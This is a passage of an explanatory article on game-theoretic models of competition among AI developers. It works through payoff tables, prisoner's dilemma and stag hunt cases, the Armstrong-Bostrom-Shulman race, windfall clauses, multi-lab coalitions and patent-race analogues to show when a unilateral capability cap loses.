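# Nash equilibrium models of AI capability races, and when a unilateral cap loses

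## What it means for a capability cap to lose

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. For about a decade, economists, philosophers and AI researchers have used it to study competition among AI developers. In their models, companies or states each decide how fast to make their AI systems more capable. Faster development usually brings a developer a larger share of the profit or power, but also a larger chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. Much of this work bears on whether a developer that limits the level or growth of its own capability (a *cap*) does worse than it would by developing at maximum speed (*racing*).

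The question became practical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing AI capability development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and other heads of rival firms voiced support. One obstacle, according to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is that a firm may refuse to slow down because it expects its competitors to carry on regardless. Critics raise the same objection about states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that an American moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Both objections concern a *unilateral* cap, which a developer keeps whether or not its rivals adopt one. A *conditional*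 cap lasts only while the rivals keep theirs.

People who say that a unilateral cap loses may mean that the capper earns less than it would by racing, that a rival overtakes it, or that the world ends up no safer. These outcomes don't always occur together, as a very small game can show.

### Two labs, two choices

Lab A and Lab B each choose a *strategy*, to cap or to race, once and without seeing the other's choice. Each pair of strategies gives each lab a *payoff*, a number that stands for everything the lab cares about. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates. If both labs cap or both race, they stay level and get 5 each. If only one races, it gets 8 and the lab that capped gets 2. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

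| | B caps | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A caps** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |

A's *best response* is the choice that gives A most, given what B does. A does better by racing whether B caps (8 against 5) or races (5 against 2). Racing is therefore a *dominant strategy*, a best response whatever the other lab does. The same holds for B, so both race. Neither can then gain by changing its own choice alone, and a set of choices with this property is called a *Nash equilibrium*. The mathematician John Nash defined it in a one-page article in 1950 (Holt and Roth, 2004, *The Nash equilibrium*).

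In the game so far, racing harms only a lab that caps alone. The payoffs in every cell add up to 10, and two racing labs do as well as two capping labs. In some other models, two racing labs do better than two capping labs before any danger is included. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely get 2 each per round, while two safe developers get 1 each. Game theorists call this ordering *Deadlock*, and it contains no dilemma because the tempting choice is also better for both players. The dilemma comes from a risk of disaster that builds up with unsafe play. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so unsafe play becomes worse for both once the risk passes about 13 percent.

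### Adding a disaster

Suppose that if at least one lab races, a disaster occurs with probability *p* and reduces both labs' payoffs to zero. The expected payoffs in every cell where a lab races are then multiplied by 1 − *p*.

| | B caps | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A caps** | 5, 5 | 2(1 − *p*), 8(1 − *p*) |
| **A races** | 8(1 − *p*), 2(1 − *p*) | 5(1 − *p*), 5(1 − *p*) |

If B caps, A's expected payoff is 5 from capping and 8(1 − *p*) from racing, so capping is a best response when *p* ≥ 0.375. If B races, A expects 2(1 − *p*) from capping and 5(1 − *p*) from racing, so racing is better for any *p* < 1. B's racing already creates the full risk, so A's cap doesn't reduce it and only lowers A's payoff from 5 to 2 if disaster is avoided.

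When *p* is below 0.375, the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*. At *p* = 0.2, the expected payoffs are 6.4 for a lone racer, 5 each for two cappers, 4 each for two racers and 1.6 for a lone capper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by this order of payoffs and illustrates it with two arrested robbers. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept silent. Racing still dominates, as it did without risk, but the labs now get 4 each when they could have had 5 each by capping.

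Above *p* = 0.375, the order of the payoffs changes. At *p* = 0.5, two labs that cap get 5 each and two that race get 2.5 each. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. This is a *stag hunt*, named after a fable from Rousseau in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Both labs capping is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both labs racing. Each lab does best by matching what it expects its rival to do.

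The result that capping is never the best response to racing depends on the assumption that one racer is as dangerous as two. If instead a single racer causes disaster with probability 0.4 and two racers cause it with probability *p*, where *p* is at least 0.4, then a lone racer expects 4.8 and a lone capper 1.2. Against a capping rival, capping is slightly better than racing (5 against 4.8). Against a racing rival, A expects 1.2 from capping and 5(1 − *p*) from racing, so capping is better when *p* is above 0.76. Capping is then the dominant strategy. So capping alone can be in A's own interest, but only if the second racer adds a great deal of danger.

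Roussel and colleagues organise their model of two states around the same pair of comparisons. They fix the chance that racing causes a catastrophe at 15 percent and vary how much harm the catastrophe would do. Above one threshold of harm, a state would pause if its rival paused, and above a second, higher threshold, it would pause even if its rival raced. If the harm to both states is below the first threshold, the only stable outcome is a race. If it is between the two thresholds, the game is a stag hunt, which they call the world of Trust.

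Researchers disagree about whether the real contest is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing to artificial general intelligence as a game in which racing dominates for both sides, but rejects that case because racing raises several risks, may have a smaller upside than supporters think, and makes opponents more likely to race too. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary single-author working paper, Dasdan (2025) counts dominance among five conditions that AI development meets, and concludes that coordination is harder here than it was for nuclear weapons. But competition alone doesn't make racing dominant. In the first version of the game above, racing is dominant at *p* = 0.3 but not at *p* = 0.4, even though the same two labs are competing for the same prize. Anyone who claims that racing is dominant therefore needs to justify their assumptions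 about the size of both the risk and the prize.

### Three ways to lose

The table below takes Lab A's cap in four situations and sets the three senses of losing side by side.

| Chance of disaster from racing | B's choice | A's payoff if it caps / if it races | Position if A caps | Overall risk if A caps / if A races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, one racer or two | caps | 5 / 6.4 | level | 0 / 0.2 |
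| 0.5, one racer or two | races | 1 / 2.5 | B ahead | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| 0.4 with one racer, 0.6 with two | races | 1.2 / 2 | B ahead | 0.4 / 0.6 |
| 0.4 with one racer, 0.8 with two | races | 1.2 / 1 | B ahead | 0.4 / 0.8 |

In the top row A's cap loses only in payoff. A gets 5 instead of 6.4, but the labs stay level and nobody faces a disaster. The second row, where the cap loses in all three senses, is the case that opponents of unilateral caps have in mind. In the third row A still gets a lower payoff and falls behind, but the chance of disaster drops from 0.6 to 0.4, which somebody outside the two labs might consider well worth A's sacrifice. In the last row B overtakes A, but A's choice still gives it the highest payoff available.

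That last row shows why the first two senses need separate names. A's payoff of 1.2 is far below the 4.8 that B expects, but A still made the better choice. It could not have had B's payoff while B raced, and its alternative would have given it only 1.

Whether a cap loses in the third sense depends on which developers' capabilities determine the risk. Fudenberg and Koh assume that risk depends only on the *frontier*, the capability of the most advanced developer. If two developers start level and only one adopts a cap, the cap therefore does nothing for safety while the other keeps racing, as in the second row. A model in which each additional racer adds its own risk will give results like those in the lower two rows.

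### Kinds of cap

A "cap" in the game can mean several policies. A developer can set a capability ceiling and train nothing above it. It can keep improving its systems more slowly, for example by *pacing*, which means developing no faster than safety advances. It can also pause, which means stopping development for a time and then resuming. Fudenberg and Koh put these policies on one scale by giving each firm a speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing), which it can change at any moment. In their model, a firm that pauses keeps the capability it has. If that capability already exceeds what safety research can handle, the danger continues through the pause and shrinks only as safety catches up.

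Real proposals mix these. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a ceiling that would expire after six months, a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The institute's October 2025 statement called for a ceiling with no end date, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support.

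Delaying a release does not by itself cap capabilities, because a company that holds a finished model back from customers may be training the next one at full speed. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) rightly counts the willingness to delay a release as part of responsible development, since a delay leaves time to find faults before the public uses the model. But the delay does not slow development, and it may even help a lab to race unnoticed. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer new capabilities stay hidden inside a firm, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds.

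### What an equilibrium leaves open

At *p* = 0.5 the labs have two equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one they will reach. Both labs prefer the one where both cap, which gives each 5 instead of 2.5. But if A has no idea what B will do and treats capping and racing as equally likely, capping gives A an average of 3 (from 5 and 1) and racing gives 3.25 (from 4 and 2.5). So A races, and B, reasoning the same way, races too. Game theorists call racing *risk-dominant* here, and it stays so until *p* passes about 0.55. When *p* is between 0.375 and about 0.55, two labs that would both keep to a joint cap may never begin one, because neither has a reason to expect the other to join.

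If one lab moves first and the other can see what it did, both can end up capping in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt (*p* = 0.5), if A caps visibly and cannot secretly reverse it, B's best reply is to cap too, which gives B a payoff of 5 instead of 4. A's unilateral cap therefore leads to a mutual one. In the prisoner's dilemma (*p* = 0.2), B would respond to A's cap by racing, for a payoff of 6.4 instead of 5, and A would foresee this and race from the start. David Hume described the second case in the eighteenth century with two farmers who each need the other's help at harvest. Neither helps first, so both lose their crops.

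Players also may not be rational enough to reach a Nash equilibrium. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. The pair did not settle into the constant defection that the theory prescribes. Nash replied that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from a single one, and that people cannot reason backwards through all hundred. His reply is fair, and an AI race is far more like the linked rounds than the single choice. *Stochastic game theory* (Goeree and Holt, 1999) reports that models explain how people play much better when they drop the assumptions of perfect rationality and perfect foresight. A stag hunt also requires more reasoning than a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab has to consider what the other lab will do as well as its own payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, its own payoffs are enough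 to show that racing is best.

### What would make a lab more willing to cap

Askell and colleagues use a table of the same shape, in which companies *cooperate* by developing responsibly or *defect* by failing to. They say a company should cooperate when cooperating has a higher expected value than defecting, given how likely it thinks the other company is to cooperate. This reasoning also applies to caps, although responsible development is broader than a cap because it includes testing and security as well as restraint. Companies can cooperate on responsible development while competing hard in research.

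They name five factors that favour cooperation. The first, High Trust, is the likelihood that the rival will cap. Each of the other four corresponds to one payoff. In the illustrative game with *p* = 0.5, a lab should cap only if it thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to cap. The last column shows how that threshold changes when one payoff moves by one point.

| Factor | Payoff it concerns | Change | Trust needed |
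|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Upside | both cap | 5 to 6 | 43% |
| Low Exposure | lone capper | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Low Advantage | lone racer | 4 to 3 | 43% |
| Shared Downside | both race | 2.5 to 1.5 | 33% |

With these numbers, adding a point to the lone capper's payoff reduces the trust needed to cap more than subtracting a point from the lone racer's. A penalty on every lab that races reduces it most, to 20 percent, because it lowers the payoffs for both racing alone and racing together. Askell and colleagues expect regulation and legal liability to work through these same two factors, which they call Low Advantage and Shared Downside. In their account, close competition has the opposite effect, because a small lead makes it more valuable to race while the other lab holds back.

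With *p* below 0.375 and the payoffs unchanged, a lab that is certain its rival will cap still earns more by racing, so assurances between the labs change nothing unless the payoffs also change. Askell and colleagues point out that repeated dealings can change them. If defecting now brings retaliation later, a lab gains less by defecting, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma may come to resemble a stag hunt. They consider the single-choice game too pessimistic for that reason. They also grant that it leaves out partial cooperation, accidental defection, and disputes over whether a company has kept its side of an agreement.

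## One-shot races in which safety costs speed

In the last section's games, each lab had only two choices, but real labs can be careful to different degrees. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team picks its own level of safety, and more safety makes it slower. The paper began as a report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016.

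### How the race works

A number of teams, *n*, try to build the first powerful AI. The race has four steps.

1. Each team receives a capability *c*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
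4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the team's *enmity*, or how much it minds a rival's win. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

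Teams in this model can't choose their capability, so strictly speaking none of them can adopt a cap. But more safety slows a team down, so a team that chooses more safety than its best response is in much the same position as one that caps its capability unilaterally.

The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 10, a team that drops every precaution adds 1 to a score that skill can raise by 10. If μ is close to 0, the teams are about equally skilled, so the least careful one wins, and in equilibrium none of them takes any precautions.

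Suppose two teams race with μ = 1.5 and *e* = 1, and neither knows any team's capability, including its own. In equilibrium both choose a safety level of 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25 percent. If one team cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.0067. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.75 to it, so it would gain 0.005. But half the time it would have won anyway, and its AI would now be 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, so it would also lose 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to cut further. In general they cancel at *s* = μ/(*en*). Both teams would prefer that both choose complete safety, which would give them 0.5 each instead of 0.375, but either could then gain by slightly lowering its own safety.

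### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know only their own capability (private information) and for teams that know everyone's (public information). In the table, *x* is the winner's capability and Δ is its lead in capability over the second-placed team. Safety levels cannot exceed 1, so the risk formula changes once μ passes a limit.

| Information | Winner's safety | Limit on μ | Chance of disaster below the limit | Chance of disaster above it |
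|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | μ/(*en*) | *en* | 1 − μ/(*en*) | 0 |
| Private | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | *en* − *e* + 1 | 1 − *n*μ/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] | (*en* − *e* + 1)^*n* / [(*n* + 1)μ^*n*] |
| Public | Δ/*e* | *e* | 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] | 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + (μ − *e*)^(*n* + 1) / [*e*(*n* + 1)μ^*n*] |

In the public case, suppose the leader's safety level is *s*. The second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, for a payoff of just under *s* − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. These payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the second team would undercut the leader if the leader's safety level were any higher.

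With μ kept at 1.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

More enmity always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. In the two-team race at full enmity, private or public information doubles the risk.

The first row shows why knowing more makes teams less careful. A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of half that capability. The strongest possible team, at 1.5, therefore chooses 0.75, the same as it would with no information, and every weaker team chooses less. With public information, the leader's safety level equals its lead. That lead is below 0.75 in three out of four races, and in those races the leader takes fewer precautions than a team with no information would. The leader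 is safer only when it is far ahead, which doesn't happen often enough to offset the close races.

In this model, the risk is never higher when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, than when they have private or public information. Private information is not always safer than public information, which gives the lower risk in the last row. Halving the enmity doubles a leader's safety at any given lead (up to a maximum of 1) when information is public, but makes a team only a third safer when it knows just its own capability. When skill matters a great deal, private information is safer again. The winner then takes risks only if every team turned out weak, and the chance of that shrinks like 1/μ^*n*. With public information, the winner takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, and the chance of that shrinks only like 1/μ.

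Private information also produces the one exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. At μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. With public information, the same change raises the risk from 12 to 27 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams, building trust between them, and favouring technical approaches in which taking risks saves little time. They were more cautious about recommending secrecy, because it can undermine the trust that an agreement needs. In 2013 they thought researchers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Companies that sell their models and publish test results now know much more about each other, so the public-information case is more relevant. The result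 also depends on teams choosing only once and at the same time. In races where rivals can react, information can support restraint.

### When one team holds back

In the two-team race, a team that is more careful than its interest requires lowers its own chance of winning and its payoff, but also reduces the overall risk. If one team chooses complete safety while the other stays at 0.75, and neither knows the capabilities, the careful team wins 35 percent of the time instead of 50, and its expected payoff falls from 0.375 to 0.347. The chance of disaster falls from 25 percent to 16, because there is no danger when the careful team wins.

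With public information, unilateral restraint by a team with a small lead can backfire. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1, then in equilibrium the second team takes no precautions, the leader takes as many as its lead allows, which is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If the leader alone switches to complete safety, it loses to the second team, which still takes no precautions, and disaster is certain.

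Neither calculation includes a response by the other team. In a one-shot race, a team cannot slow down because its rival has, or start fast and become more careful as the danger gets closer. Some supporters of unilateral caps hope that others will follow, but a one-shot model excludes that possibility. If a unilateral cap loses in such a model, that shows only that a team is worse off adopting one when its rivals do not respond.

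### Sharing the prize

A team that minds losing less will take fewer risks to win. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) used this idea to study the windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues had proposed in 2020. Under such a clause, AI firms promise in advance to give a large share of any enormous profits to good causes.

Bova and colleagues added two quantities to the race. The pledge, τ, is the share of the prize that the winner gives away. The donation enmity, *d*, measures how much a firm minds the money going to those causes, on the same scale as *e*, so that at *d* = 0 a donated dollar is as good as one it keeps and at *d* = 1 it is as bad as a disaster. A successful AI is then worth 1 − τ*d* to the winner instead of 1, and the firms behave exactly as they would in the original race with a lower enmity:

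effective enmity = *e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*)

In the earlier example of a leader 0.3 ahead at full enmity, with *d* set to 0.5, a pledge of about 82 percent lowers the effective enmity to 0.3, the size of the lead, so the leader can choose complete safety. It has given away most of the prize, but its expected payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.59 because it no longer runs a 70 percent risk of getting nothing. The loser's payoff rises from 0 to 0.41.

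When capabilities are public, as here, such a pledge benefits everyone as long as *d* is no more than 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the leader's safety without the clause. Any *d* up to 0.5 therefore qualifies, unless the leader was already completely safe and has nothing to gain. Firms that sign before they know their capabilities must pledge the whole prize to guarantee full safety. Even so, with two firms, μ = 2 and *e* = 0.5, Bova and colleagues find that the firms gain by signing if *d* is at most about 0.4. This limit rises as the race gets more dangerous, because the firms would probably never have enjoyed the prize they give up. With many competitors, firms would sometimes sign even if they would rather a rival won than have the money donated.

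These results compare a race in which every firm has signed with one in which none has. Bova and colleagues make the clause take effect only once every competitor has joined, so that no firm risks pledging alone. Their payoffs suggest that a lone pledge would have some effect, because rivals who preferred the pledger's charities to its profits would mind losing to it less. Enforcement is a harder problem. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves pointed out that a firm that has just won a prize this large may be powerful enough to obstruct any court that tries to collect.

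### How market structure changes the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe but delays it. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share of it goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

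They also find that the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm once the market exceeds a critical size, but the firms race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, reports Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe reaches a firm whether or not it races, so it may as well race and hope to win.

In an invented example, AGI is worth 10 to the winner, and every firm loses 10 in a catastrophe. If two firms race with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, each expects 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5. If ten firms race with a 20 percent risk, each expects 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, and all ten would be better off if AGI were impossible. But a firm that withdraws while the other nine continue at the same risk expects −2. Each firm therefore stays in the race, though it could sincerely say that it wished there were no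 race. UChicago Harris suggests that this is why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while they invest billions in development. A firm can benefit from a rule that binds everyone even if it would lose by adopting the same restraint alone.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on how dangerous AGI is changes direction at the critical market size. In a market with few firms, extra resources can lower the danger because firms spend some of them on safety, so a policy such as a limit on computing power might do harm there. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, regulation of resources, and a cautious public project that competes with the private ones can help in some conditions.

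They also find that a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to slower, safer development, because its competitors slow down in response. The outcome differs from that of the careful team in the two-team race because here the competitors learn of the commitment before they choose their own speed.

### How many labs have to cap?

With two labs, a cap is either unilateral or mutual, but with more, some may cap while others race. The labs that cap may still end up better off than if none had. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) worked out how many participants must hold back for this to happen. The title refers to ice hockey players who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the others did. One told *Newsweek* that nobody would mind if the league forced everyone to wear one.

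Schelling extended the prisoner's dilemma to any number of players. Each player does better when more of the others give up their dominant strategy. He defined *k* as the size of the smallest group whose members would gain if they did so together, even if nobody else joined.

Suppose there are five labs. A cap subtracts 3 from the payoff of the lab that adopts it and, by making everyone safer, adds 1 to every lab's payoff, including that lab's.

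| Labs that cap | Payoff to each capper | Payoff to each racer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | – |

A lab that caps alone loses 2. If three labs cap, they break even, and if four cap, each gains 1, so *k* is 4. Racing is still the dominant strategy, because a lab that gives up its cap always saves 3 and loses only 1. The lab that stays outside a coalition of four gets 4, more than it would get by joining and more than any of the capped labs get.

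If the caps are unilateral, nothing holds the four labs together, since any of them would get 3 instead of 1 by racing. If each cap is conditional on the other three, a lab that leaves ends the arrangement and gets 0, so the four can stay together without the free rider. The labs would have to be able to make these conditional promises binding before they choose, much as the windfall clause takes effect only when the last firm has signed.

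The number of labs outside a coalition may matter more than the number inside. In Schelling's whaling example, if enough ships hunt without limit, the whalers who hold back won't be better off for it, however many of them there are. The same could happen to a coalition of AI labs if slowing down drew new competitors into the field. The new entrants might raise *k*, so that a coalition that reached the original *k* would still be too small.

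### When one lab sets the risk for everyone

In the five-lab example, each cap makes everyone a little safer, but that isn't always so. The economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low island, Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so any extra height elsewhere is wasted. Economists call this a *weakest-link* problem. AI development has the same structure if the danger depends only on the least careful lab, or only on the most advanced one.

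Suppose instead that caps provide a safety benefit, worth 5 to each lab, only if all five labs cap. A lone capper now loses 3, and four cappers also lose 3 each, so the smallest coalition worth joining is all five. But when the other four cap, the fifth lab gets 2 by joining them and 0 by racing, so it no longer has a reason to free-ride. The dilemma has become a five-player stag hunt. As this reasoning predicts, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found in the laboratory experiments of *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* that people free-rode least when the smallest contribution set the result for everyone.

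Brooks objects in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that an anxious islander could build a wall around his own land and stop depending on his neighbours. This is a good objection to the island example, but it applies to AI only if a lab or country could protect itself against an accident in another lab. That may be possible for smaller harms, but the models here assume a disaster that harms everyone.

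An AI race also differs from Anarchia because it offers a prize to the lab that takes the least care over safety, while the inhabitant with the lowest wall wins nothing. If the fifth lab could win a prize worth more than 2 by racing alone, it would race, and the other four labs' caps would achieve nothing.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models labs competing for a prize. Each lab chooses a number *x*, which measures how loosely it restricts its technology. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the highest *x*, so the least restrictive lab is the weakest link. If there is no catastrophe, a lab's chance of winning the prize is its own *x*^α divided by the sum of every lab's *x*^α, where α measures how decisive an advantage is. With two labs, the one whose *x* is 10 percent higher has a 57 percent chance of winning if α = 3 and a 95 percent chance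 if α = 30.

A lab that is stricter than the loosest one gains by loosening until it draws level, since this improves its chances of winning and adds no risk. So in any equilibrium in which labs don't randomise, all of them are equally loose, however differently they value the prize. A cap below that level therefore loses in all three senses. Polborn recalls Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who at first thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk setting the atmosphere on fire. In the model, this means putting no value on victory. Such a person has no reason to loosen his restrictions, but his restraint doesn't make the world safer if the rival project carries on.

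How loose the labs can stay without anyone wanting to go further depends only on the lab that values winning most. Polborn works through a case in which the risk rises in proportion to *x*. Suppose that lab values victory over defeat at a tenth of what it would give to avoid a catastrophe. His formula gives these chances of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium:

| Labs | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
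| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

A single developer would take no risk, but two labs may accept a 42 percent risk of destroying everything for a prize that neither values very highly, because a slight advantage almost entirely determines who gets it.

In this model, the risk falls as labs are added, whereas it usually rises in Armstrong and colleagues' race and in the 2026 paper that Polborn co-wrote. With more labs, slightly loosening safety is less likely to win a lab the prize, but the lab still bears the catastrophe in full. In Armstrong and colleagues' race without information, a small cut in safety adds the same amount to a team's chance of winning however many rivals it has. But the cut does harm only if that team wins, which becomes less likely with every team that joins. In the 2026 paper, the additional firms divide a fixed pool of resources. Whether merging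 two labs would make the rest safer therefore depends on which of these models fits the actual race.

Polborn's model always has a second equilibrium, in which every lab drops its restrictions entirely, because holding back is pointless if the others have dropped theirs. But if the labs chose in sequence and each could see the earlier choices, only the safest equilibrium would remain.

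## Leaders, laggards and the size of the prize

The further ahead a leader is in Armstrong and colleagues' race, the more precautions it can take without losing. Economists studied a similar problem in the 1980s, in patent races between firms, with no risk of disaster. They asked how big a lead must be before the rival gives up, because the leader can then slow down and still win.

### When a laggard gives up

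*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) describes two firms whose chance of making a discovery grows with the time they have spent on research. The patent is valuable enough to pay for one firm's research but not for two. If one firm starts slightly earlier and neither can work faster than the other, the later firm gives up at once, even though its chance of winning might be almost as good as the leader's. Both firms can foresee that the leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor. From then on the leader will never quit and the follower will have to, so the follower quits at the start to save its money. The paper calls this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

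A follower stays in the race only if it has some chance of taking the lead. When research has several stages, a follower may get lucky and finish a stage first. It can also take the lead when firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay. In another version of the race, each firm can advance zero, one or two steps per period, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Neither firm sees the other's latest move until the period ends.

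| Gap | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| None | two steps | two steps |
| One step | one or two steps, at random | two steps or quits, at random |
| Two steps or more | one step | quits |

A leader two steps ahead can go at the slow, cheap pace it would choose alone. A leader only one step ahead can't rely on that pace, because the follower would sprint and draw level. Suppose the patent is worth 10 and sprinting two steps costs 2. A leader with one step to go takes the slow pace 40 percent of the time, just often enough to make the follower indifferent between sprinting and quitting. If the patent is worth 20, the leader takes the slow pace only 20 percent of the time. A bigger prize therefore makes it harder for a leader one step ahead to slow down, but makes no difference to a leader two steps ahead. Halving the delay in seeing a rival's moves halves the gap at which a follower will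 still compete.

The prize may also matter more to one side than to the other. In Harris and Vickers's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), two competitors take turns spending money to move towards a finishing line. The proof in Vickers's doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), works backwards from that line. If A can afford to finish in one move and B can't, B spends nothing, because A would finish at its next turn. A is then safe and can take as many moves as it likes. A is also safe wherever it can afford to reach this safe zone in one move, provided B can't do the same, and the argument repeats back to the start. In positions between the two competitors' safe zones, whoever moves first wins. The winner usually behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition can affect only its first move.

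The safe zones depend on how much each competitor values winning. If moves are very frequent, both sides are equally patient, and progress grows with the square root of spending, a competitor that values the prize four times as much as its rival can make the rival give up while being up to twice as far from the finish. A leader might therefore be unable to discourage a state that is behind but thinks its survival is at stake.

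These results exclude luck, but luck gives a laggard some reason to keep trying. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. In a related model in Vickers's thesis, a competitor wins by getting a set number of stages ahead. Both competitors slow down markedly once one has a lead, but neither stops, and the leader still works harder than the follower.

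Patent races differ from AI races in two ways that matter here. Only the winner of a patent race gets anything, whereas an AI company can earn money from the second-best system. It therefore has a reason to continue even when it has no hope of winning. A laggard in AI may also be able to catch up by dropping precautions, which puts everyone at risk.

### A lead when racing can end in catastrophe

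In a May 2026 preprint, Roussel and colleagues built that second possibility into a model of two states. Each state chooses a safety level *s*, which is 1 for a pause and 0.85 for a race. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*. *W* is the *winner's advantage*, which ranges from 0 to 1 and has the same role as enmity in the previous section. If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both states get −*C*.

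The leader is ahead by a capability gap Δ. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

*P*_win = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

and loses with probability *P*_lose = 1 − *P*_win. The uncertainty σ sets how much luck counts. At σ = 0.1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.3 gives 95 percent.

A state that races while its rival pauses gains the equivalent of 1 − *s*, or 0.15, in capability. The constant *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ is that gain divided by the uncertainty, σ. When σ = 0.1, *B* is 1.5, which raises an evenly matched state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

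Suppose that the laggard pauses and the leader considers racing. Racing would raise the leader's chance of winning from *P*_win to a higher value, *P*_R. Each extra chance of a win is worth *W*, so the gain is *W*(*P*_R − *P*_win). But a leader that wins by racing has a 1 − *s* chance of catastrophe, in which it gets −*C* instead of 1. The expected cost is therefore *P*_R(1 − *s*)(1 + *C*). Pausing is a best response when the cost is at least as large as the gain, which simplifies to

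*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)](1 − e^(−*B*))*P*_lose − 1

With *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 and neither state ahead, the threshold is 1.59. A safe loss is worth zero at *W* = 1, so each state will pause when its rival does if it thinks a catastrophe is at least 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good. If one state leads by 0.3, its threshold falls to −0.75. Since *C* can't be negative, that leader will pause even if it thinks a catastrophe would be no worse than a safe loss.

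### Pausing while the rival races

The condition for a unilateral pause is stricter:

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)](e^*B* − 1)*P*_lose − 1

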